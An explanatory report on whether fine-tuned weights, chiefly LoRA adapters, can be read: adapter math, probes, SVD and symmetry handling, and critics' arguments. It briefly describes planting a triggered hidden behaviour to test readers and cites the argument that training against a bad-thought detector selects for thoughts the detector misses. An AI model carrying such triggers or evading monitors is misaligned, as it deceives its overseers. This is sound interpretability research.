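# Do neural network weights carry readable meaning? Evidence from LoRA adapters and other fine-tuned weights

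## What is being asked, and what an adapter's weights are

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as the next word, through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it learns in training and multiplies by are its weights, or parameters. A large language model can have billions or even trillions of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, developers start with random values, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts them to make the correct answer slightly more likely. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, whether the model is translating a recipe or writing code.

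A network in use also produces activations, the intermediate values it computes for a particular input. If a layer with weight matrix W receives an input x, the entries of W are weights and the entries of Wx are activations. The activations change with the input, while W stays the same. Quanta Magazine likens the weights to a perfect map of a brain and the activations to readings from an electrode on every neuron. Anyone with the model's files can obtain both, but the numbers "don't add up to an explanation".

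*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Much of the work it surveys concerns activations, which researchers can collect only by running the model on chosen inputs. Reading the weights alone would require no inputs. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) points out that many publicly available fine-tuned models have incomplete descriptions, so the weight file may be the only reliable source of information about them. Running many models to find out what each one does takes a lot of compute, and the results depend on the prompts.

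This report asks whether a person or a program can tell what a model does by looking at its weights. A single network's weights have little to be compared with, but with thousands of related networks, researchers can relate differences in the weights to known differences in training. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, call research that treats trained weights as data in this way "weight space learning". Fine-tuned copies of one model are the most convenient networks for this research.

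### From a base model to an adapter

Fine-tuning takes a network that has already had general training, called the base model, and trains it further on something narrower, such as legal contracts or a few photographs of one dog. The resulting change in the weights is called the weight update, written ΔW, and equals the fine-tuned weights minus the base model's weights.

Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapters as Data*, note that different updates are comparable because each one modifies the same underlying weights. Networks trained from different random values lack that common reference. Even two networks that compute the same function can have their numbers in different places, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, doesn't change the function.

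Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight, so the update is as large as the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. Take a layer that computes h = Wx, where W has m rows and n columns. After fine-tuning it computes

h = (W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx.

Nothing so far limits ΔW, which has m × n free entries. Hu and colleagues guessed that adaptation needs only a simple change, one of low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output: every column of a rank-1 matrix is a multiple of one single column. They therefore froze W and wrote the update as a product of two thin matrices,

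ΔW = BA, with B of size m × r and A of size r × n,

where the rank r is far smaller than m or n. With a multiplier α for the strength of the change, the layer's weights become W + αBA. (Hu and colleagues write the multiplier as α/r, which amounts to the same thing when r is fixed.) The pair of matrices, repeated for each layer that the developer chooses to adapt, is a LoRA adapter. Reading the product from right to left shows what it does: A condenses the n numbers of the input into r numbers, and B spreads those r numbers over the m outputs. Whatever the adapter contributes to that layer passes through a channel r numbers wide.

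A case small enough to check by hand has B = (2, 1) as a column and A = (1, 0, 3) as a row. Their product has the rows (2, 0, 6) and (1, 0, 3). Storing five numbers in place of six is no great saving, but the saving grows quickly with size. The general count, which *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, is r(m + n) numbers for the adapter against m × n for the full matrix:

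| Layer | Rank | Numbers in a full update | Numbers in the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 8 | 1,000,000 | 16,000 |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 8 | 16,777,216 | 65,536 |

Training begins with random values in A and zeros in B, so their product BA is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the base model. After training, a user can add BA to W, so that the model runs as fast as the base model, and can subtract it to switch tasks. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only two kinds of matrix in each layer. Storing the base model and a hundred adapters would take about 354 gigabytes, compared with about 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

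Savings of this size explain why adapters are so plentiful. Grävinghoff and colleagues report that public repositories now hold hundreds of thousands of them. An adapter contains only the change to the base model, where most of the network's abilities reside, and this limits what anyone can learn from it. LoRA is a restricted form of fine-tuning rather than a separate kind of method, since raising r to the full rank of W in every matrix roughly restores the freedom of ordinary fine-tuning.

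### An adapter as one point

To compare adapters, a researcher first flattens each one into a single list of numbers by writing out the entries of every A and B in a fixed order. The small adapter above becomes (2, 1, 1, 0, 3), a point in a five-dimensional space called the weight space. A second adapter of the same shape gives another point in that space, and the researcher can measure the distance between the two points, average them, or draw a line from one to the other.

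The best-known collection comes from *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (Dravid and colleagues, 2024). They used rank-1 adapters to fine-tune one image generator about 65,000 times, each time on pictures of a single synthetic face. Each flattened adapter is a point with roughly 100,000 coordinates, so the whole collection is a table with about 65,000 rows and 100,000 columns.

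Flattening the factors can give different points for the same model, because different pairs of factors can have the same product. For example, doubling B and halving A moves the point but doesn't change the model. Flattening the product BA avoids this but makes the list much longer, with a million numbers instead of 2,000 for the layer in the table's first row.

### How researchers study weights

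Some studies map the points without using any labels, looking for groups or main directions of variation. The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the mean of all points, then the direction in which they spread most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. For example, three adapters with two weights each might lie at (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). Their mean is (2, 4), and all three lie on a line through it in the direction (1, 2), which is the first principal component. This component accounts for 100% of the variance, so one number per adapter, its position along the line, can replace the two weights.

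Real collections of adapters are harder to summarize with a few components. Grävinghoff and colleagues trained a neural network to compress about 5,700 of the face adapters into codes, then ran PCA on the codes. The first component held 3.1% of the variance, the top ten 11.9% and the top 256 together 40.9%. A two-dimensional plot of the first two components would therefore leave out more than 90% of the variance. PCA also ranks directions only by variance, so someone still has to find out whether a given direction corresponds to anything a person would name.

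Other studies train a probe, a simple classifier or regressor that predicts a known property of each model from its weights, and test it on models it has not seen. They usually report AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. For example, suppose a probe for baldness gives two bald-face adapters scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three others 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The bald-face adapter has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC is useful for rare properties, where a probe can be accurate without detecting the property. Only 2.5% of the face adapters are labeled "bald", so a probe that always predicts "not bald" is right 97.5% of the time, but its AUROC is 50%.

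In an edit, the researcher changes the weights and runs the altered model to see what has happened to its output.

Close readings take one adapter at a time and ask what its matrices respond to and what they produce. They rely on singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called the singular value. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0) sends the second input to the first output at strength 3, and the first input to the second output at strength 1. These are its two pieces, with singular values 3 and 1. A LoRA update of rank r has at most r pieces per matrix, so there is far less to read than in a full weight matrix. The rank-1 example above has one piece, where u is B scaled to length one, v is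 A scaled to length one, and σ is √50, about 7.07. Doubling B and halving A leaves u, v and σ unchanged.

Checking a reading of this kind requires a known answer, so researchers plant a behaviour in a test model. For example, they train the model to recommend one brand of tea whenever a user mentions rain, then see whether a reader who has not been told about the behaviour can recover it from the weights.

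### Four claims of rising strength

"The weights carry meaning" can stand for at least four claims, and each needs its own evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate them, using a three-level ladder from the theory of causation. The lowest level is association (does A go with B?), the next is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the highest is counterfactuals (in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next level up. Of 186 claims marked in 50 papers on the internals of models, roughly half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the method supported. This is only a rough estimate, because language models did most of the marking and agreed only moderately on how much a given sentence asserted.

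The weakest claim is that *a property can be predicted from the weights*. For example, a probe predicts from the file alone whether a face adapter was made from pictures of someone wearing glasses. To support the claim, the probe must beat chance on adapters that are neither in its training set nor near-copies of those that are. The face collection's 64,974 adapters represent only 9,256 distinct identities, according to Grävinghoff and colleagues, so a random split puts near-identical adapters for the same person in both the training and test sets. Even a sound result shows only that the weights contain the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes on activations scored considerably above chance on a property distributed as random noise, which could not help with the task the network was trained for. Similarly, a probe on an adapter might pick up a side effect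 of the training data that has no bearing on what the model produces.

A stronger claim is that *similar models lie near each other*. For example, adapters for arithmetic word problems would be closer to one another than to adapters for writing code. This claim is stronger because the property must show in the overall distance, whereas a probe can succeed by using one direction among 100,000. The evidence for it would be that, under a distance measure fixed in advance, nearest neighbours share a task more often than expected by chance. The test must also rule out shared training settings as the cause, since two adapters may look alike only because they began from the same random A. The result also depends on how the weights are represented. In *W2T*, Han and colleagues searched a mixed pool of adapters for those trained on the same task as a given adapter, and scored the rankings on a scale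 where 100 means that every match comes first. Comparing the raw weights scored 35.73 on average, while comparing summaries that a neural network had learned to make from them scored 65.71.

A stronger claim, about control, is that *moving the weights along a direction changes one property*. The edited adapter is θ + tn, where θ is the original point, n the direction and t the size of the step. For example, adding the "glasses" direction to the adapter for a particular face should produce the same face with glasses. Dravid and colleagues report this kind of result for several facial attributes. A probe can find the direction, but testing control requires generating images before and after the edit, with the same prompts and random seeds, on adapters that played no part in finding n. The result should be compared with a step of equal length in a random direction. Other properties need to be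 measured too, because where beards and maleness go together in the collection, a direction fitted to either will tend to change both. A successful edit yields what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle, but leaves open whether the model's own computation uses that direction.

The strongest claim is that *the weights explain how the model computes its output*. Suppose an adapter makes a language model reply in French whenever a question is about food. An explanation would identify the input direction that responds to food, the output direction that the adapter then adds, and the steps by which later layers of the base model turn that addition into French words. It should predict the replies to untried prompts. Removing the identified piece should stop the behaviour, and putting it back should restore it. Identifying a planted behaviour is not enough, because a reader can correctly name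 what an adapter does without knowing how it does it.

Removal tests can miss a component that matters to the computation, because removing it may not change the output. Quanta Magazine describes some networks with many independent clusters of components that do exactly the same job, and others in which the remaining components took over the work of a part researchers switched off.

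## The argument that weights cannot be interpreted

Critics who call weights unreadable make several different claims. Some mean that nobody understands the numbers today. Others argue that a concept has no location in the weights, that weights mean nothing until an input passes through them, or that predicting something correctly from weights is not the same as understanding them. A study of adapters can refute one of these claims without refuting the others.

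### "Giant inscrutable matrices"

The best-known phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he describes modern AI systems as "giant, inscrutable matrices of floating-point numbers" (a format computers use to store decimals) that people nudge towards better performance until they "inexplicably start working". In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, last revised in May 2025, he argues more specifically that graphs of a layer's attention don't help us tell whether the system was planning to kill us.

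Yudkowsky doesn't think reading the matrices would be enough to make AI safe. He argues that finding a harmful plan in a moderately capable system wouldn't tell anyone how to build a stronger system without one. If developers train a model against a detector of bad thoughts, they select partly for better thoughts and partly for thoughts the detector misses. He also expects the contents to be alien, so even someone who could read the matrices would probably find little that translates into human concepts.

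Yudkowsky's position is milder than the word "inscrutable", which suggests that nobody could ever read the weights. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares call themselves fans of interpretability and recall urging a foundation to spend a billion dollars on it. They guess that the field is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be. They also say that researchers usually study the activations, to learn what a model is "thinking", rather than the parameters, which bear on the harder question of why it thinks that.

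Specialists largely agree that they do not yet understand how neural networks work internally. Yudkowsky and Soares recount that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false.

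There is less agreement about progress. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that the conventional wisdom for decades had been that models were inscrutable "black boxes", and that this had changed. A month later, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argued that years of work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computation, have given no insight into AI behaviour because the field rests on a flawed assumption. It cites Google DeepMind's decision to give less priority to sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler pieces. The success or failure of a method for activations is only weak evidence about whether weights can be interpreted.

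A probe that detected glasses from a face adapter's file would disprove the literal statement that nobody has any idea what is in the matrices, but it wouldn't answer Yudkowsky's question about plans. Answering that would require the strongest of the four claims, an explanation of how the model computes its output. The explanation would have to cover a property as important as planning, in a model whose makers hadn't deliberately trained it in.

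His expectation that the contents will be alien is easier to test. If moving the weights along a modest number of directions that people can name accounted for most of the differences between fine-tuned models, the contents would be largely familiar. A few successful edits wouldn't show this, because a researcher who tests only attributes that people have names for would miss any others.

### Whether the matrices are to blame

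Some defenders of neural networks reply that weights are hard to read because of what the network has learned. A language model learns from text about nearly everything people discuss, and any system that predicted the text equally well would have to store a comparable amount. Even simple facts have exceptions (tires are black unless they're muddy). The same knowledge could be written as a diagram of causes and effects, but a line stating that node 48,213 affects node 907 with strength 0.03 is no easier to read than an entry in a matrix. Matrices may even be among the more readable options, because anyone with the file can look up every number and the multiplications happen in a fixed order. A brain-like system, made of cells that fire at irregular times, would be harder to record and follow.

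The same defenders also say that inscrutability reflects the limits of the reader rather than a property of the weights. An astronomer in 1600 might have called Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions inscrutable, but Kepler used them to find his laws of planetary motion.

The comparison with astronomy makes neural networks seem easier to understand than they may be, because planets follow short laws and nothing guarantees that a trained network does. Unlike astronomers, engineers could also try to design what they study, building an AI system that keeps its goals separate from its knowledge of the world. They might then understand the goals even if the knowledge stayed opaque.

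Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, starts from a similar premise and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Researchers understand the procedure that produces a network, because they wrote it, but nobody knows in any detail what solution training has found. If the problem is complex, even the simplest solution may be too complex for anyone to hold in mind. Gyges predicts that in a system with nothing wasted, the only correct explanation would be the system itself. This applies at most to a complete explanation, since a short account of one behaviour can be correct while leaving out everything else.

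Adapters offer a way to test whether weights are hard to read because what they have learned is complex or because they are matrices. In the first case, an update that teaches one face or one narrow task should be much easier to read than one that teaches many things at once. In the second, the two should be about equally hard to read. The updates would need to have the same size and rank, since a smaller matrix is easier to read whatever it has learned.

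### Knowledge without a location

*Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2024 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, goes further than Yudkowsky and calls the study of weights and activations "pretty doomed".

The author thinks a king is better understood by looking at the contact between farmers and bandits than by looking at his molecules. The molecules may hold some information about his role, but it is spread across all of them, and an observer who misses a small fraction easily loses it. Likewise, training leaves imprints of the world in a network, but the author sees no reason for an imprint to gather in any one spot, whether among the weights or the activations. The author considers it more relevant, in principle, to study how outside things, such as the training data, influence the network, but allows that future designs may concentrate what a network learns.

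One commenter asked what "one spot" means. The commenter agreed if it means particular entries in the list of weights, but said that researchers then have to find another way to represent the weights that separates the parts of the learned algorithm.

A small example shows how a property can correspond to a direction in weight space without being stored in any single weight. Suppose that adapters have only two weights, that glasses move an adapter by (0.6, 0.8), and that a beard moves it by (0.8, −0.6). The adapter for a bearded face with glasses is then the sum, (1.4, 0.2). Neither number alone represents either property. Multiplying this point by the glasses direction, entry by entry, and adding the results gives a glasses reading of 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1. The same calculation with the beard direction also gives 1. For a face with glasses and no beard, the glasses reading is 1 and the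 beard reading is 0.

A property spread over many weights needn't be fragile, either. If a direction of length one runs evenly through 100,000 weights, each of its entries has a size of about 0.003. When an adapter lies one step along this direction, setting any 1% of its weights to zero lowers the reading by only 1%. The king's molecules would be a poor comparison for a property stored like this. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks store properties this way.

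Another commenter defended the study of activations but conceded the point about weights. The commenter argued that a network benefits from distinguishing situations in which kings matter from those in which they don't. Concentrating that signal in one place among the activations is useful because later steps can then refer to it instead of to many incomplete copies. The commenter saw no similar reason for signals to be concentrated in the weights.

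The author answered that methods such as sparse autoencoders find features of text rather than of reality. A model may represent the word "king" without representing everything a king does to a kingdom. The dispute is then about which concepts a network has, rather than where a concept is. This matters less for adapters, because a direction that puts glasses on a face in a picture would support the claim about control even if the model represented very little about eyesight.

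The post also considers grouping training examples by their gradients, the changes each example would make to the weights, but raises the problem that every gradient is as large as the network. Later in the discussion, the author imagines splitting a network's weights into a sum of parts due to plants, animals and fungi. An adapter trained on one subject is roughly one of these parts, stored in a far smaller file.

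The reply that meaning lies in directions rests on an assumption that some interpretability researchers doubt. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent many of the quantities they compute as directions in activation space. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that the features a model computes with needn't form a set of building blocks for its activations. Neither these doubts nor the evidence for directions in activations carries over directly to weight space, where a direction is a difference between models, not something that one model detects in an input.

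The best evidence against the view that meaning is spread out across the weights would be a single direction that controls the same property in many new adapters. Clusters of similar models would be weaker evidence, since the distance between two models can be the sum of many scattered differences. If each adapter needed its own direction for the same property, that would support the critics.

### Weights without inputs

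Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program and its activations to the program's memory. The instruction y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. Likewise, he argues, nobody can understand a parameter without understanding its input and output activations. The same argument applies to adapters. If A = (1, 0, 3), the adapter responds most strongly to the third input, but we can't tell what it is responding to without knowing what the base model represents there.

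Olah still thinks researchers should study the weights, because they are a finite description of what the network does on every possible input. There are far too many inputs to try them all, since their number grows exponentially with their dimensions. A hundred on/off inputs already allow about 10³⁰ combinations. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), which uses the same comparison with compiled programs, calls the weights "the fundamental thing you want to understand". Olah proposes to understand them by breaking the activations into pieces that make sense separately, so that each weight connects two such pieces.

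Even then, some connections may be misleading. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, and some of the weights between features are by-products of this overlap. A 2025 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread calls these "interference weights" and proposes to separate them from the "real weights". The researchers think work on AI alignment can probably ignore most of the interference, but they aren't fully convinced. They suggest that the answer may determine whether a whole network can be analyzed mechanistically.

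*The limited upside of interpretability* argues more broadly that the behaviour of an advanced AI in its environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no shortcut reaches the outcome faster than working through all the steps. If so, the most efficient way to predict what such a system will do would be to run it rather than read its internals. According to the post, coarse models could still make some reliable predictions. A probe that correctly predicted that an adapter produces faces with glasses would therefore not contradict the post, because that prediction is coarse.

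According to Paper Notes' *Circuit Insights*, a summary of a 2026 conference paper, explanations based only on activations miss how features connect to each other and to the output. The paper considers whether the weights alone can reveal the meaning of features that lie close to single words, without a large set of example inputs.

Collections of adapters avoid part of the problem. If the adapters share a base model and equal updates are written the same way, a given difference in weights has much the same context in every adapter. Labels from training then supply its meaning. A program that predicted the subject of unseen adapters from their files would refute the view that weights carry no information without inputs, but it wouldn't refute Olah's argument, because the meaning would come from the labels. Refuting his argument would require correctly explaining a model's computation from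 its weights, without using activations or labels.

### Prediction without understanding

Someone could accept that a probe works perfectly and still deny that anybody understands the weights. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast neural networks with Deep Blue, IBM's chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have said what each number meant, that it meant nothing else, and roughly how changing it would affect the program. Linking a number to a concept is a much smaller achievement, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to a biochemist suspecting that a protein has something to do with Parkinson's disease.

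They apply this standard even to a success they admire. When some language models claimed that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, the research lab Transluce traced the mistake in one model to activations associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. Suppressing the activations for dates and verses corrected the answer. Yudkowsky praised the work but pointed out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. He added that knowing loose associations for millions of positions is not the same as knowing the full meaning of one.

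Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against explanations at the wrong level. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds wants to hear about gears, not quantum fields. Similarly, a list of all the weights determines what a model computes, but it isn't an explanation at the right level.

The objection is sound for probes and clusters, but the Deep Blue standard is too strict in requiring a meaning for every number. If properties lie along directions, individual weights may have no separate meaning even in a network that someone understands completely. It would be fairer to ask what a direction changes, what else it affects and how the effect grows with the size of the step. We can answer these questions by editing the weights, so evidence of control meets part of the objection. Meeting the rest requires an explanation that holds on untried prompts, and even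 then a different explanation might fit the same behaviour.

How much this matters depends on the use. A website that screens uploaded adapters for forbidden material needs reliable predictions but doesn't need to know the mechanism behind them. The mechanism matters more for predicting how a model will act in a situation unlike any that researchers have tested, because a probe that was accurate on past adapters may not be accurate there.

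## Why one model can be written in many weights, and how to compare adapters anyway

Measuring the distance between two models, or training a probe on thousands of them, makes sense only if the same position in each list of weights plays the same role. This is usually not true of networks trained separately. Positions mostly correspond when models share a base model, but LoRA adds another ambiguity.

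### Reordered neurons

Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden neurons, P and Q. P multiplies x by 1 and Q multiplies it by −2, and each passes on its result only if it is positive. The output is 3P + Q, which is 3 when x = 1 and 2 when x = −1. If we list each neuron's incoming and outgoing weight, starting with P, we get (1, 3, −2, 1). Starting with Q gives (−2, 1, 1, 3). Both lists describe the same network, but their cosine similarity is only 0.13, where 1 means two lists point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated.

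Averaging the two points gives (−0.5, 2, −0.5, 2). This network still outputs 2 when x = −1, but outputs 0 when x = 1, where both originals output 3. A layer with ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and each hidden layer can be reordered independently.

To find out whether two trained networks correspond, researchers often move in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and measure performance along the way. If performance doesn't drop much, the networks have linear mode connectivity. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, a 2026 paper, researchers found such connections in 2020 between networks that had branched off from one partly trained network, and a 2022 conjecture held that independently trained networks are also likely to be connected once the neurons of one are reordered to match the other's.

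Some of the matching programs described in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) work through the network layer by layer, from input to output. A map of thousands of models needs an ordering that suits all of them at once, but according to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), the published evidence supports the conjecture only for pairs. That paper's own experiments with three networks at a time suggest that a larger group may be able to share one ordering if the networks are very wide. Averaging even a matched pair can produce a poor network, because the averaged network's activations may vary too little. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) calls this problem especially serious in deep networks.

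Fine-tuned copies of one base model largely avoid the problem. Suppose row 5 of the frozen matrix W belongs to one neuron. An adapter that changes this neuron must change row 5, since the same change in row 9 would alter a different neuron. Reordering the whole matrix W + ΔW would preserve the function, but the difference from W would then include the reordering of W itself, which is generally far too large a change for a low-rank adapter to hold. In *Learning on LoRAs*, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) make the same point and add that simple methods merge fine-tuned models well, while differences in neuron order seriously harm merging for networks trained from scratch.

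The correspondence isn't perfect. If the base model has two nearly identical neurons, one adapter may change the first and another adapter the second, with almost the same effect. Training can also find different solutions to the same task that no reordering would make equal.

### Different factors with the same product

Doubling B and halving A is only one of many ways to rewrite an adapter without changing the model. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

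(BG)(G⁻¹A) = B(GG⁻¹)A = BA.

The pair (BG, G⁻¹A) therefore gives the same update as (B, A). The set of all such matrices G is the group GL(r), so the literature calls this GL(r) symmetry. At rank 1, G is a nonzero number. At rank 8, it has 64 entries and can reorder or blend the eight channels between A and B. Each adapted matrix in the network can have a different G.

Let B = (2, 0) as a column and A = (1, 3) as a row. The update BA has the rows (2, 6) and (0, 0), and the flattened factors are (2, 0, 1, 3). Here is what happens to them for a few values of G:

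| G | Flattened factors | Update BA | Cosine similarity with the original factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 1, 3) | (2, 6), (0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (4, 0, 0.5, 1.5) | the same | 0.81 |
| 10 | (20, 0, 0.1, 0.3) | the same | 0.55 |
| −1 | (−2, 0, −1, −3) | the same | −1 |

With G = −1, the flattened factors point in exactly the opposite direction, giving a cosine similarity of −1 with the original, although the model is unchanged. If we instead reverse the signs in A only, the update becomes −BA, so the adapter has the opposite effect. Its flattened factors are (2, 0, −1, −3), and their cosine similarity with the original is −0.43. By this measure, the adapter with the opposite effect is more similar to the original than the adapter with the identical effect.

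The cosine similarity of two adapters' updates can be computed without writing out the updates in full. It depends on the sum of the products of their matching entries, and for BA and B′A′ this sum equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (BᵀB′)(A′Aᵀ), where both brackets are r × r matrices. For G = 1 and G = 2 in the table, the brackets are 8 and 5. Their product, 40, is also the squared length of the update, so the cosine similarity is 1, as it should be when both factorizations give the same update. Pairwise similarities are not enough for a probe, however, because it takes each adapter as a list of numbers.

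### W2T's canonical form

The method that Han and colleagues propose in *W2T* rewrites every update in one agreed way before any program learns from it. This canonical form is the singular value decomposition of ΔW, the list of pieces σuvᵀ ordered by strength. It depends only on the product, so G has no effect on it. Decomposing ΔW directly would be slow, because a full m × n matrix is large. Han and colleagues get the same pieces from the factors in three steps:

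1. Apply a QR decomposition to B and to Aᵀ. This writes a matrix as QR, where the columns of Q have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and the small matrix R records how to recombine them. With B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A, the update is ΔW = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to the core M = R_B R_Aᵀ, which is only r × r. Multiplying by Q_B and Q_A preserves lengths and angles, so M has the same nonzero singular values as ΔW.
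3. Multiply the core's output directions by Q_B and its input directions by Q_A. The results are the directions u and v of the full update.

In the example, B has length 2 and direction u = (1, 0), while A has length √10, about 3.16, and direction v = (0.32, 0.95). The core is the single number σ = 2 × 3.16 = 6.32, and the canonical form consists of u, v and σ. With G = 2, the lengths become 4 and 1.58, and their product is still 6.32.

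With G = −1, the procedure may return u = (−1, 0) and v = (−0.32, −0.95), because the two minus signs cancel. Every piece has this ambiguity, so the procedure can return a rank-8 update in 2⁸ = 256 versions. A fixed rule removes the ambiguity, such as requiring the entry of u with the largest absolute value to be positive.

Tied singular values are harder to deal with. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has two singular values, both equal to 1. It can be split along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), but (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) work equally well, as does any other pair at right angles. Han and colleagues acknowledge both ambiguities and rely on a fixed procedure to return the same answer each time.

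Exact ties should be rare in trained adapters, but near-ties are also a problem. For example, one matrix might stretch its first input by 1.01 and its second by 1, while another stretches the first by 1 and the second by 1.01. The two updates are almost the same, but the strongest direction is (1, 0) in the first matrix and (0, 1) in the second. A canonical form guarantees that equal updates get the same representation, but similar updates can still get very different ones. W2T partly avoids this by treating the pieces of each matrix as a set, weighted by strength, so that swapping two pieces matters less, but this doesn't help when a near-tie blends their directions.

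In Han and colleagues' check, the shortcut's singular values differed from those of a direct decomposition by about three parts in a million, and the time fell from 73 milliseconds to less than one. They also rewrote trained adapters with random matrices G. The program's summaries of the adapters barely changed and its predictions stayed largely the same with the canonical form, but both changed sharply without it. The algebra almost guarantees this result, so the test mainly shows that the code works.

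A more informative experiment trained the same program on flattened factors instead of the canonical form. The program's accuracy on face adapters fell nearly to that of programs that ignore the ambiguity. This is good evidence that the representation matters, but the canonical form also separates strong pieces from weak ones, which may itself improve accuracy.

### Putting the symmetry into the predictor

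Putterman and colleagues took a different route: they left the factors as they were and designed a predictor whose answer cannot depend on G. Their network, GL-net, multiplies B on the left by a learned matrix Φ and A on the right by a learned matrix Ψ. Then it multiplies the two results together:

(ΦBG)(G⁻¹AΨ) = ΦBAΨ.

G cancels whatever its value. Φ and Ψ also shrink the update, typically to 32 × 32, so an ordinary neural network can process the resulting 1,024 numbers. The intermediate pair (ΦB, AΨ) changes with G in the same way as the original factors, a property called equivariance. Putterman and colleagues prove that multiplications of this kind are the only equivariant linear maps. They also designed an equivariant nonlinear step, but a single linear layer was often enough.

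They compared GL-net with simpler ways of preparing the weights. One rotates the factors of each adapter to match those of a chosen template as closely as possible. This corrects for any rotation or reflection, including G = −1, but not for G = 2. Another keeps only the singular values of the update, which G can't affect, but this discards all information about direction. For example, reversing the signs in B reverses the update but leaves every singular value unchanged. The table shows what each of these methods, and W2T, does to a rank-8 update of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

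| What the predictor receives | Same after G = −1? | Same after G = 2? | Numbers per matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened factors | no | no | 65,536 |
| Factors rotated to a template | yes | no | 65,536 |
| Singular values only | yes | yes | 8 |
| Full product BA | yes | yes | 16,777,216 |
| W2T's pieces | yes, with a sign rule | yes | 65,544 |
| GL-net's compressed product | yes | yes | 1,024 |

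A large enough network could in principle learn from flattened factors that G doesn't matter. But when Putterman and colleagues trained a network on flattened factors from celebrity-face adapters that had started from different random values, it fitted the adapters it had seen and did no better than guessing on new ones.

Signs and ties cause no problems for GL-net, because a small change in ΔW always makes a small change in ΦBAΨ. GL-net also accepts adapters of any rank, since r disappears when the factors are multiplied. But the ambiguity restricts the design of its layers, and its compressed numbers depend on the property it was trained to predict. W2T removes the ambiguity before training, so any standard architecture can process the result. It also splits each adapter into input and output directions that a person can examine one at a time.

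### The effect of the starting values

Because B starts at zero, the first step of LoRA training changes only B. To see why, let g be the m × n matrix of slopes that tells the training algorithm how the error changes with each weight of the layer. The slope for B is then gAᵀ, while the slope for A is Bᵀg, which is zero. With plain gradient descent and step size η, the result is

B = −ηgAᵀ and ΔW = −ηgAᵀA.

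The training data enter through g, while A still holds its random starting values. Later steps change A, but experiments suggest that it keeps a strong trace of those values.

*Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) reports an experiment with adapters for the language model RoBERTa-large. The B matrices were similar when adapters learned the same task from different starting values, and differed when adapters learned different tasks. The similarity of the A matrices depended on the starting values instead, and was highest when adapters for different tasks had started from the same A. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) describes a similar pattern in LLaMA2-7B, a larger language model fine-tuned on classification and summarization. With different random seeds, A matrices had little in common even for the same task, while B matrices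 were relatively similar.

Both experiments compared the spaces spanned by the factors, which don't depend on G. Two B matrices can span the same space and still have very different entries, so these results don't mean that a researcher can discard A and compare flattened B matrices.

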